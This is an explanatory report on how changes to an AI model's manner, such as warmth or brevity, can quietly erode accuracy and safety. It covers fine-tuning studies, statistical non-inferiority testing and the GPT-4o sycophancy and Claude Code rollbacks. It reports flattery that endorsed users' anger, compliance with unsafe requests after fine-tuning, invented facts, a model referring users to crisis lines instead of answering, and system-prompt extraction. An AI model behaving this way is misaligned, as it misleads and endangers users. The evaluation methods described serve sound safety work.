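The prompt lowered Llama's accuracy by 16 points on false beliefs and 12 on medical questions without changing its weights, so damage from training can't explain these losses. They count against the broad claim that warmth isn't a root cause, although the same prompt raised Llama's maths score by 26 points and made GPT-4o-mini much more honest under pressure. Shi and colleagues suggest the long prompt may have helped Llama organise its reasoning.

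The comparison has its own confounder, because the minimal prompt includes an instruction to focus on accuracy and the Oxford prompt doesn't. Some of the loss may come from removing that instruction. A better control would be a prompt of similar length that includes the same accuracy instruction but doesn't mention warmth.

GPT-4o-mini's 11-point drop on trivia may also come from the scoring. The test accepts only exact matches with a reference answer, so it can mark a correct answer wrong for its friendlier wording. A person or a language model would have to grade the same answers to show whether the facts were wrong.

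The prompt that put accuracy first did better than the warm one on most of these tests. This shows that asking for warmth needn't reduce accuracy, at least when the prompt also specifies what to do if the two conflict. The prompt didn't solve sycophancy, though, since GPT-4o-mini still agreed with the user 89% of the time on questions of opinion, and Llama 77%.

### When the user is upset

Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to test how models respond to emotional messages. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one. This gave 13,312 emotional versions with the same correct answers. They tested Llama and DeepSeek before training, after uniform warm training and after training that varied the tone by subject.

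The results don't reproduce the Oxford pattern, in which emotion widened the gap between warm and original models. On trivia, for example, emotional messages lowered the untrained Llama's score by 4 points and the warm Llama's by 5. On medical reasoning, they lowered the untrained model's score from 43% to 29% and the warm model's from 53% to 49%. The untrained Llama sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering their medical question. Training on medical examples may have taught the other versions to answer.

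Emotional messages raised honesty under pressure in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes models more careful. A model may instead sometimes respond to the person's distress and never write the misleading article. The effect was larger when the emotional sentence came last, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

EMOFACT is a weaker test of the Oxford result than it may seem, because its factual questions don't include a false belief stated by the user. In the Oxford study, sadness reduced accuracy most when the user also stated such a belief. A warm assistant has little reason to give a sad user the wrong capital of France unless the user has already suggested it.

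### Training a model on its own answers

A developer may also want to know whether training itself does harm, regardless of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (June 2025). They took 14,624 harmless questions and answers from each of two public collections. They trained one copy of the model on the human-written answers and another on the model's own answers to the same questions. They then measured how often each copy complied with 440 unsafe requests.

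Training on human-written answers made the model much more likely to comply. Training on its own answers had far less effect. With one collection, the model was safer than the original after one pass through the data and slightly less safe after several. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage came mainly from new content or formatting in the examples, not from the mechanics of training.

This *self-answer control* measured compliance with harmful requests, so it doesn't directly explain errors about medicine or trivia. But it suggests why training on the original answers in the reply might have done so much harm. ChatGPT wrote those answers, so the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had to learn its habits even when the tone was unchanged. A developer could avoid much of this by rewriting the model's own answers instead.

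Even the layout of the examples can matter. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that training on surface formats can weaken a model's refusals.

Fraser and colleagues also repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% with the same data and settings. A difference of a few points between one warm model and one control could therefore be due to chance. Neither side in the warmth dispute reports results from several seeds.

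### An experiment that would decide

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues show that, with their training data and settings, warm models make more errors than cold ones, especially when users are sad or mistaken. Shi and colleagues show that heavier training on similar conversations can damage small models without added warmth. Ibrahim interpreted the result fairly narrowly in PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, saying the takeaway isn't that "warmth is bad".

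The evidence favours some real effect of warmth, because the cold control and the prompt tests both point that way. Its size compared with neutral training remains unknown. An experiment could measure it as follows:

1. Each model answers the same set of user messages. These answers form the self-answer control.
2. One language model rewrites them in a warm, a neutral and a cold version of similar length. People check that all three make the same factual claims and correct the user equally often.
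3. The researchers train separate copies of each model on the four sets, with the same settings and at least five random seeds. They train further copies on ChatGPT's original answers, to measure how much damage unfamiliar text does.
4. They test every copy with multiple-choice and open questions. The open questions come in four forms: plain, with a sad remark, with a false belief, and with both.

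If the warm copies make more errors than the neutral ones, warmth is responsible. If both do worse than the self-answer control by the same amount, the rewriting is responsible. If the copies trained on ChatGPT's answers do worst, unfamiliar text explains much of the loss. If the warm copies fall behind only when the user states a false belief, the training probably left their factual knowledge intact but made them less likely to contradict people. Adding examples of kind but clear disagreement would then be a better remedy than reducing warmth.

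A developer with less time can choose the controls that address the most likely explanations:

| Control | Result to look for | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the original answers | The control keeps its accuracy | Any training on these conversations causes the loss |
| Training on a neutral rewrite | The control keeps its accuracy | Rewriting the answers causes the loss |
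| Training on a cold rewrite | The control keeps its accuracy | Any strong change of tone causes the loss |
| Training on the model's own answers | The control keeps its accuracy | The mechanics of training cause the loss |
| Training on a random sample of the same size | The sample does more damage than the matched set | Matched examples do less damage only because there are fewer of them |
| A warm system prompt, compared with a neutral one of equal length | The warm prompt lowers accuracy | The loss requires a change to the weights |
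| Adjusting for answer length | The gap remains | Shorter or longer answers explain the errors |
| Checking the rewritten answers for facts | The warm and neutral versions make the same claims | The warm examples taught false information |
| Repeating the training with several seeds | The gap is larger than the variation between runs | One unlucky training run explains the loss |

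## Testing for losses in safety-relevant skills

Developers can use a matched control to explain a loss only after they notice the loss, and an average score can hide it. Suppose questions from people with false medical beliefs make up 1% of an assistant's test items. If training for warmth cuts the success rate on those items from 95% to 45%, the overall score falls by 0.5 points (1% of 50 points). Most developers would attribute a drop that small to chance.

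To catch such a loss, a developer can test the important skills one at a time:

1. Choose a *protected set*, the list of safety-relevant skills that the change of manner may not worsen beyond a stated margin.
2. For each skill, collect test items in which the new manner pulls against it.
3. Set the margin before running any tests.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same items under the same conditions.
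5. Release the new version only if the results rule out a loss larger than the margin for every skill on the list.

### Choosing the skills and straining them

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that developers keep a frozen set of tests covering the product's core uses and the failures they have already seen, and rerun it after every change to the model or its prompt templates. Adding a new personality to the system prompt counts as such a change.

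*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that these tests, like a success constraint in training, protect only the skills they cover. A developer should therefore choose which skills to test based on how the system could hurt someone, not on which tests already exist, and add a skill to the tests whenever they miss a fault.

A damaged skill can also look intact if the test is too easy. A fast robot that stops for a toddler ten metres away has demonstrated little, because a much worse robot would have stopped too. Each skill needs some items on which the new manner could plausibly cause a failure:

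| Protected skill | New manner | Items that put them in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false medical belief | Warmer | A sad user states the belief |
| Giving a necessary warning | Briefer | The shortest correct answer omits a danger, as with bleach and descaler |
| Refusing a harmful request | More agreeable | The user flatters the assistant or keeps insisting |
| Answering a harmless request | More cautious | The request resembles a harmful one, such as poisoning rats |
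| Stopping for a person | Faster | Someone steps into the robot's path at the shortest distance that still allows a stop |

The developer should report these items separately from ordinary ones, since they don't measure how often users would meet the problem.

### Setting the margin

The margin is the largest loss the developer would accept in return for the new manner. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) bases it on the smallest difference that matters in practice, fixes it before anyone sees the data, and advises a smaller one where wrong actions are especially harmful. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always pick one that the new version passes.

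A margin is easier to judge when converted into a number of wrong answers. If an assistant answers a million medical questions a month, a margin of 2 percentage points permits up to 20,000 additional wrong answers a month. The same margin might be tolerable for film trivia, but hardly for drug doses.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies a margin to a different kind of change, the compression of models that write code. Its margin is 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 tasks. For comparison, moving from a model with 3 billion weights to one with 7 billion gained at least 5.2 points. The main verdicts are the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, but it lets readers see how much the verdicts depend on the margin.

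### The paired non-inferiority test

Two versions of a model usually agree on most items, so the items on which they differ carry the information about the change. Let b be the number that only the old version got right, c the number that only the new version got right, and N the total. The measured drop is

d = (b − c)/N

Its standard error describes how much d would vary from one sample of items to another. The variance formula in Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, gives

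SE = √{[(b + c)/N − d²]/N}

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around d. If the developer repeated the whole test many times with fresh items of the same kind, about 95% of these ranges would contain the true drop. A release decision needs only the upper end, because the worry is that the true drop is larger than it looks. The one-sided 95% bound is approximately

d + 1.645 × SE

A *non-inferiority test* passes the new version if this bound is below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that the test assumes the new version is unacceptably worse unless the data refute this.

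Suppose that among 2,000 items, 60 are newly wrong and 40 newly right. The drop is 1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 0.50, so the upper bound on the drop is about 1.8 points. The new version passes if the margin is 2 points, because the bound is below it.

The drop is also statistically significant. If the versions were equally good, each of the 100 changed items would be equally likely to change in either direction, and 60 or more would get worse only about 3% of the time. This is the one-sided McNemar test, which Kübler and colleagues use to detect damage from compression. So the new version is probably a little worse, but by an amount the developer decided beforehand to accept.

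Now suppose the developer tests only 200 items and finds 6 newly wrong and 4 newly right. The measured drop is again 1.0 point. A fair coin lands heads at least 6 times in 10 flips about 38% of the time, so the drop is not statistically significant. But the standard error has grown to 1.6 points and the bound to about 3.6, so the new version fails.

| Items | Newly wrong | Newly right | Measured drop | 95% bound | Significant drop? | 2-point margin |
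|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Yes | Pass |
| 200 | 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | No | Fail |
| 2,000 | 120 | 50 | 3.5 | 4.6 | Yes | Fail |
| 2,000 | 60 | 60 | 0.0 | 0.9 | No | Pass |

The failures in the second and third rows call for different responses. In the third, the drop almost certainly exceeds the margin, and the developer has to change the new version. In the second, the developer doesn't know and should test more items. (With so few changed items the formula is also rough, and an exact method would be better.)

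A result of "no significant drop" is therefore not evidence of safety, because the test may have been too small to find the damage. A developer who releases every version that shows no significant drop could get almost any version through by testing it on ten items. By contrast, a small sample makes the non-inferiority test harder to pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* similarly warns that people often misread a confidence interval containing zero as evidence that two methods are alike.

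If 5% of items change between right and wrong and there is no true loss, about 770 items give an 80% chance of passing a 2-point margin. A 1-point margin needs four times as many. Testing both versions on the same items reduces the number needed. In the first example, if the old version was right 90% of the time, testing each version on a separate set of 2,000 items would have raised the bound for the same drop to about 2.6 points, and the new version would have failed.

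### Flips behind a level score

In the last row of the table, the score doesn't change, but 60 answers that used to be right are now wrong. Some of these flips would have happened anyway. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on 25,282 items with the same command, and 1.3% of the items flipped between right and wrong. Changes to hardware or software that should have made no difference flipped 2.4 to 2.8%. Models round their calculations, and small differences in rounding can lead to different answers.

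The number of flips is a poor measure of damage. One compressed version of the model flipped 8.7% of items and stayed just as accurate, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

The kind of flip still matters, because an assistant can become more dangerous while its score stays the same, for example if the newly wrong answers omit warnings about bleach and the newly right ones convert inches to centimetres. Someone should read the newly wrong answers, and a second run of the old version will give a rough idea of how many to expect by chance. *SAGE* (2026) reports a related figure, the share of previously solved items that an accepted edit breaks. In its tests of self-improving agents, this share on one benchmark was 42.8% under a simple acceptance rule and zero under a statistical one.

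Items that never flip lengthen the test without helping to detect a drop, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them. On a benchmark of 12,032 items, they removed almost half and kept 86 to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. A developer who does this for a non-inferiority test must still divide by the original number of items. Otherwise, removing 1,000 stable items from the first example would double the drop to 2.0 points and raise the bound to 3.6, although neither version had changed. Kübler and colleagues also chose which items to remove by adding randomness to the model's answers, and an item that doesn't flip under that randomness may still flip when the assistant becomes warmer.

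### Rare failures

A robot that stops for a person in all 300 trials may still have a failure rate of about 1%. With failure rate p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

and this stays above 5% until p reaches about 1%. In general, n trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n, again with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%.

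A failure rate of 1% is high for a robot that has to stop for a toddler 20 times a day, since it would fail about once every five days. Short runs of success can't rule out much higher rates. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) mentions a humanoid that crossed a beam 0.2 metres wide twenty times without failure. Twenty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

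Trials under difficult conditions can be more informative. If failure is ten times as likely when a toddler steps out at the last moment, the developer learns about as much from 300 such trials as from 3,000 ordinary ones. But the factor of ten is an estimate, and the developer needs some evidence for it.

### Many skills and many updates

Suppose a developer tests 20 protected skills, and each significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each. The developer then gets fewer false alarms but misses more real losses, which is a bad trade-off when those losses can hurt people.

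Requiring all 20 non-inferiority tests to pass has the opposite problem, because a harmless version will often fail at least one. With 770 items per skill, each undamaged skill passes 80% of the time, so all 20 pass only about 1% of the time if the results are independent. Raising the chance that all 20 pass to 90% takes about 2,200 items per skill. The rule needs no correction for multiple testing, since a skill that has declined by the full margin already has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. A short list of protected skills with thorough tests is therefore better than a long list that even a harmless version would rarely pass.

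Pooling all the items into one test avoids both problems but can miss a loss confined to one skill. When Kübler and colleagues tested a lightly compressed model, the pooled test did not flag it (p = 0.21), but a test of the largest drop on any single benchmark did (p = 0.014). They recommend pooling to detect damage spread across many tasks and the largest-drop test to detect damage to a single task.

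A model can also lose a skill gradually over repeated updates. If each version is allowed to score up to 2 points below the one before, five updates can lower the score by 10 points without any version failing the test. The developer should therefore also compare every new version with a fixed earlier one.

*TAME* (2026) shows how losses can occur when a program repeatedly edits a prompt. It used a margin to set the minimum gain required to accept an edit, rather than the maximum loss allowed. Without a margin, 45% of the accepted edits brought no gain in the test average, and in 7 of 10 runs some later prompt scored more than 0.02 below an earlier one. In two runs, a single category of tasks fell more than 0.2 below its starting score. When each edit had to improve the score by at least one standard error, neither kind of drop happened, and the final gain was about the same with a third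 as many accepted edits.

### Training runs and judges also vary

The confidence bound accounts for the choice of items but not for differences between training runs. Fraser and colleagues found that identical training runs differed by up to 9 points in harmful compliance. Results also varied when they tested the same model five times, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The *temperature* setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and their Llama models complied with more unsafe requests, on average, at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0.

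A developer should therefore run its tests more than once, on the exact weights and at the temperature that users will get. If the developer later repeats the training, even with the same data, it should test the new weights too.

The same judge should grade both versions of the assistant. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in language models that graded essays, and each change made the grading noticeably stricter or more lenient, with no consistent direction. If the judge is updated after grading the old assistant but before grading the new one, the update could create an apparent loss or hide a real one. It is safer to keep the old assistant's answers, not just their grades, and grade both sets again with one judge. The original judge may no longer be available, because a provider can withdraw it, as happened to one model during the study.

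### Judges that mistake nonsense for danger

Even if the judge stays the same, its verdicts can mislead when the new version of the model writes answers unlike those the judge was built for. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on harmless material. One dataset consisted of school science questions answered with a single letter. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections and used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, to judge the responses.

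Some models trained on single letters also answered the unsafe prompts with little more than a letter. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a letter gives no help with committing a crime. In the versions that did best on the science questions, the share of answers marked unsafe rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen-3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen-3-8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety. Training an assistant to be extremely brief could cause the same error.

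Their conclusions also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model to prompts from SORRY-Bench, but more to prompts from BeaverTails-Intent.

The results also depended on the judge. As training on general instructions continued, Llama Guard rated Llama-3.2-1B's answers as less harmful, while a second judge, which measured compliance whether or not the answer was harmful, showed compliance rising overall. This can happen because a model can comply harmlessly. Fraser and colleagues, for example, saw a Llama model respond to a request for hate speech with essentially harmless text. Anyone building the protected set therefore has to specify whether the skill is refusing or avoiding harm.

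Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely another language model finds a text, alongside every safety score, because high perplexity can indicate incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the training data, so that a model trained to choose letters gets a harmful request as a multiple-choice question. Reading a sample of the flagged answers takes even less effort and would have revealed the single-letter answers immediately.

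Tests on robots can produce the opposite error, in which incompetence looks like safety. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe tasks with hazardous ones that need similar movements. Robot models trained only on the safe tasks also got better at the hazardous ones. On several hazardous tasks, the model with the lower completion rate committed to the dangerous action more often. A robot that has become slower may likewise run out of time before it does harm. The test should record how far the robot got in the task, not only whether it finished.

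### How many trials a robot comparison needs

An assistant can answer 2,000 questions in minutes, but robot trials are slow because someone has to reset the table after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 per setting. That is enough to detect a large difference. For example, about 20 trials of each version distinguished a towel-folding robot that succeeded 56% of the time from a better-trained one that succeeded 92% of the time.

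Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials. Snyder and colleagues ran a robot 100 times in each of two settings, one with more distracting objects than the other. It succeeded 68% and 59% of the time, and no method they tried could establish a difference. Nor could they establish one between two robot models that succeeded 68% and 76% of the time. They estimate that if those were the true rates, a confident answer would need up to 500 trials of each model. It would be alarming if a robot's rate of stopping for people fell by 9 percentage points, but most published robot experiments are too small to detect a drop of that size.

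*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point with other numbers. With 20 trials of each version, an 18-point difference in success rate still leaves more than a 1 in 10 chance that the version that scored lower is better. Measuring one version's success rate to within 10 points takes about 100 trials. The Toyota Research Institute runs 50 trials per task and version on real robots and 200 in simulation. Its evaluators don't know which version they are watching, and the order is random.

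Scoring mistakes seem to be a smaller problem than small samples, at least in that laboratory. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and corrected only five.

### Tests that may stop early

Because these trials are so expensive, evaluators want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But they can't repeat an ordinary statistical test after every few trials, because each repeat is another opportunity for a convincing result to appear by chance. Running a test with a 5% error rate at five evenly spaced points raises the overall error rate to about 14%. *AnyRank* (2026) notes that such flexible stopping underlies many common forms of *p-hacking*, the practice of analysing data until something looks significant. In a safety test, an evaluator who stops when the results look good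 may release a robot that has lost safety-relevant skills.

Some tests remain valid however often the evaluator looks. They work like a series of bets. In Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the two robots' scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If robot 1 is no better than robot 0, the bets don't pay on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who stops at 20 and declares robot 1 better is therefore wrong at most 5% of the time.

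Adding a margin δ turns this into a non-inferiority test:

1 + ξ(r_new − r_old + δ)

Now the bets make no profit on average if the new version is worse by δ or more. With a margin δ of 10 points and ξ = 0.5, the stake is multiplied by 1.05 whenever both versions succeed, so the new version passes after 62 pairs of successes. If the new version fails once where the old one succeeds, the stake is multiplied by 0.55, and the evaluator needs 13 more pairs.

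Early stopping saved trials in five comparisons on real robots, which had a budget of 500. When each trial was scored only as a success or failure, the best method needed 376 trials. When scoring gave partial credit for completing parts of a task, the betting method needed 286. In simulation, partial credit and early stopping together reduced the number of trials by about 70%.

Partial credit is a better way to score tasks like laying a breakfast table than protected skills. A robot that notices a toddler and brakes but still hits the child would earn most of the credit, because it completed most of the steps. For such a skill, the evaluator should either count only full success or measure how close the robot came to the child, looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

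*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses bets to reduce the number of human labels needed. A language model judges the old and new versions' answers to every prompt, and people then check one prompt at a time until the method can classify the update as better, worse or within a stated tolerance. The chance of a wrong decision stays below a chosen limit no matter when the checking stops.

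Zhou and colleagues found that a standard method that concentrates human checks on prompts where the judge is unsure needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. A confident judge can still be wrong, and one such mistake on a rarely checked prompt would change the estimate so much that the test can make only tiny bets. Their method therefore has people check confident verdicts more often. This matters for changes of manner because a judge biased toward warmth may be confidently wrong about exactly the answers the developer needs to check.

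### Checks for robots that keep learning

Nguyen and colleagues' survey, published in September 2026, extends the idea of a protected set to humanoids that go on changing after people have bought them. Such a robot might adjust its own walking or learn how its owner likes to receive a cup. The survey proposes that every update pass these checks in order, with the cheapest first:

1. The change is small enough for someone to detect and reverse if it turns out to be harmful.
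2. The updated robot behaves safely in a simulator or in a learned model that predicts what its actions would do.
3. No skill in the protected set has become worse. The survey calls this rule *monotonicity*.
4. The robot's goals still match what its operator and users want.

Throughout this process, people can pause the updates, restore an earlier version or lock a component such as a tested walking controller. If an approved update still makes the robot fall, a separate controller can soften the impact.

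The third check is needed because an update can improve average performance while removing a rarely used behaviour that safety depends on. It covers only protected skills because a robot has to forget some things, such as how its old gripper worked. The check also needs a margin, because no finite number of trials can prove that a skill hasn't declined at all.

Nguyen and colleagues propose tracking a robot over its lifetime with a *safety-regression rate*, the share of update steps at which it violates its protected constraints. Violations at 3 of 50 steps give a rate of 6%. The rate counts a slightly late stop the same as a serious collision, so an operator would need to record severity as well. They also propose a forgetting rate, which compares each skill's score with its earlier best and averages the results over all skills. This catches slow declines over many updates, but the averaging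 could hide the loss of a single skill.

According to the paper, no known humanoid system enforces the monotonicity rule, and no known benchmark tests whether a humanoid can improve from its own experience while its surroundings and body change.

Time is one obstacle to testing. A robot with ten protected skills would need 3,000 trials to bound each failure rate at about 1%. At a minute per trial, that takes 50 hours, and the trials would have to be repeated after every update. Simulation is much faster, but it becomes less accurate as the robot's joints wear.

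## Releasing a change of manner and reversing it

Some losses appear only after release, when people use the system for their own work. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tested a change of manner, released it because the results were good, and then withdrawn it.

### Claude Code's faster default and shorter messages

In February 2026, Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with a high default for reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks. For some users, it thought so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort, so the company knowingly accepted the loss in exchange for speed.

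Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, with a notice at startup and a selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the high default, because users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks. Most people never change a default, so a developer who makes the faster, less reliable option the default is in effect choosing it for them.

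The other change of manner was a length limit. Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April, tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. It limited text between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command) to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no regression in several weeks of internal tests.

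While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations (*ablation*). The length limit caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April, after four days.

A drop on one evaluation among many could be due to chance, but the same drop in two models is harder to attribute to chance. The line may have done harm because its exception for difficult tasks covered only final answers. Between tool calls, a model can write down what it found in one file before it edits another, and it may need some of that text to do the task.

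Anthropic adds that the line hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Ablation can miss such combinations. If two lines each discourage the model from writing down its plan, removing either alone may change nothing.

### How overlapping changes hid the causes

A bug unrelated to manner made the investigation harder. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that users could resume them more quickly. The program should have done this once per session, but it did so again at every later turn, and the model kept working while losing the record of why it had chosen its approach.

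| Change | In effect (2026) | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Those left on the default |
| Caching fault | 26 March to 10 April | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Those using the new system prompt |

If medium effort lowered the success rate by 3 points and the caching fault lowered it by 20, users in early April would have lost 0, 3, 20 or 23 points, depending on their settings and whether their sessions had sat idle. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, users with idle sessions would still have been down 20 points and might have concluded that medium effort had never been the problem.

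Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first. Many employees used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the caching fault harder to find. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory at the time, that users were simply getting used to the tool and noticing its flaws more.

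A company can use its logs to tell such explanations apart. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny in an online forum, told one user that the company's records showed high effort on every request the user had sent, so the default effort setting wasn't to blame. In that user's transcripts, the model had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model vary how much it reasons on each turn. Anthropic later listed three causes, and this feature wasn't among them.

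Users' own logs are harder to interpret. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 of their own Claude Code sessions. The model read 6.6 files per edit in early February and only 2.0 in mid-March, while interruptions by the user rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. But the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 between 13 February and 7 March, a period mostly before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Something else must explain much of the decline, perhaps the new model released in February. The user also began running many more sessions at once in early March, which makes the later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

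Complaints had circulated for weeks before Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong, and that some users felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. It announced these changes to its process:

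- More of its staff will use the exact public build.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, with continued ablation of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

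### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the aim was to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

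Before the release, OpenAI's tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive response from users.

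Drawing on interviews with current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A version called HH won the A/B test partly because its users were more likely to return each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to praise people and prolong the conversation, and created a discussion channel about sycophancy. In its post, however, OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

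The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the change. According to the hacker, the earlier prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

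That version, called GG, was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because it had brought gains in maths, science and coding. The same weights held those gains and the flattery, so OpenAI could not return to an older version's manner without losing the gains too. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some versions early, add tests for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates. For GPT-5, it made a sycophancy score part of the training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic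 replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. If OpenAI used similar scores for training and testing, these figures may overstate the improvement.

OpenAI soon had a chance to use the new tests, because users found GPT-5 too cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company made the model say things like "good question" more often, and that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That result depends on what the tests count as flattery, since frequently praising questions is already close to it. Commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5%.

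### What a staged release can catch

Users exposed both problems. Claude Code's users complained about the quality of their work. With GPT-4o, users in the A/B test approved of the new version as a group, but within days other users publicly mocked its flattery. Ratings and return visits had measured whether people liked the answers, while the complaints included examples that OpenAI could read. Anthropic also credits the users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults.

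In a *staged release*, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to more only if the results remain good. If the developer chooses those users at random and compares them with the rest over the same days, ordinary swings in mood affect both groups equally. With such a comparison, Anthropic could have learned much sooner whether the March complaints were more than normal variation. A staged release can also reveal faults that laboratory tests rarely trigger, such as one that appears only after a session sits idle for an hour.

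A staged release can't reveal a harm that registers as a success in its measurements. OpenAI's A/B test was a small staged release, and the flattering version won. A longer test with the same measurements might only have made the company more confident in that version.

Rare harms are also easy to miss. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's estimate, made after GPT-5's release, that 0.07% of users, or 7 in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a change of manner doubled the number to 14 in a group of 10,000 users, while a comparison group of the same size still had 7. If the change had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction about 9% of the time, so the developer might well dismiss the increase. Across the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time of the GPT-4o update, the same doubling would mean 350,000 more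 people showing possible signs.

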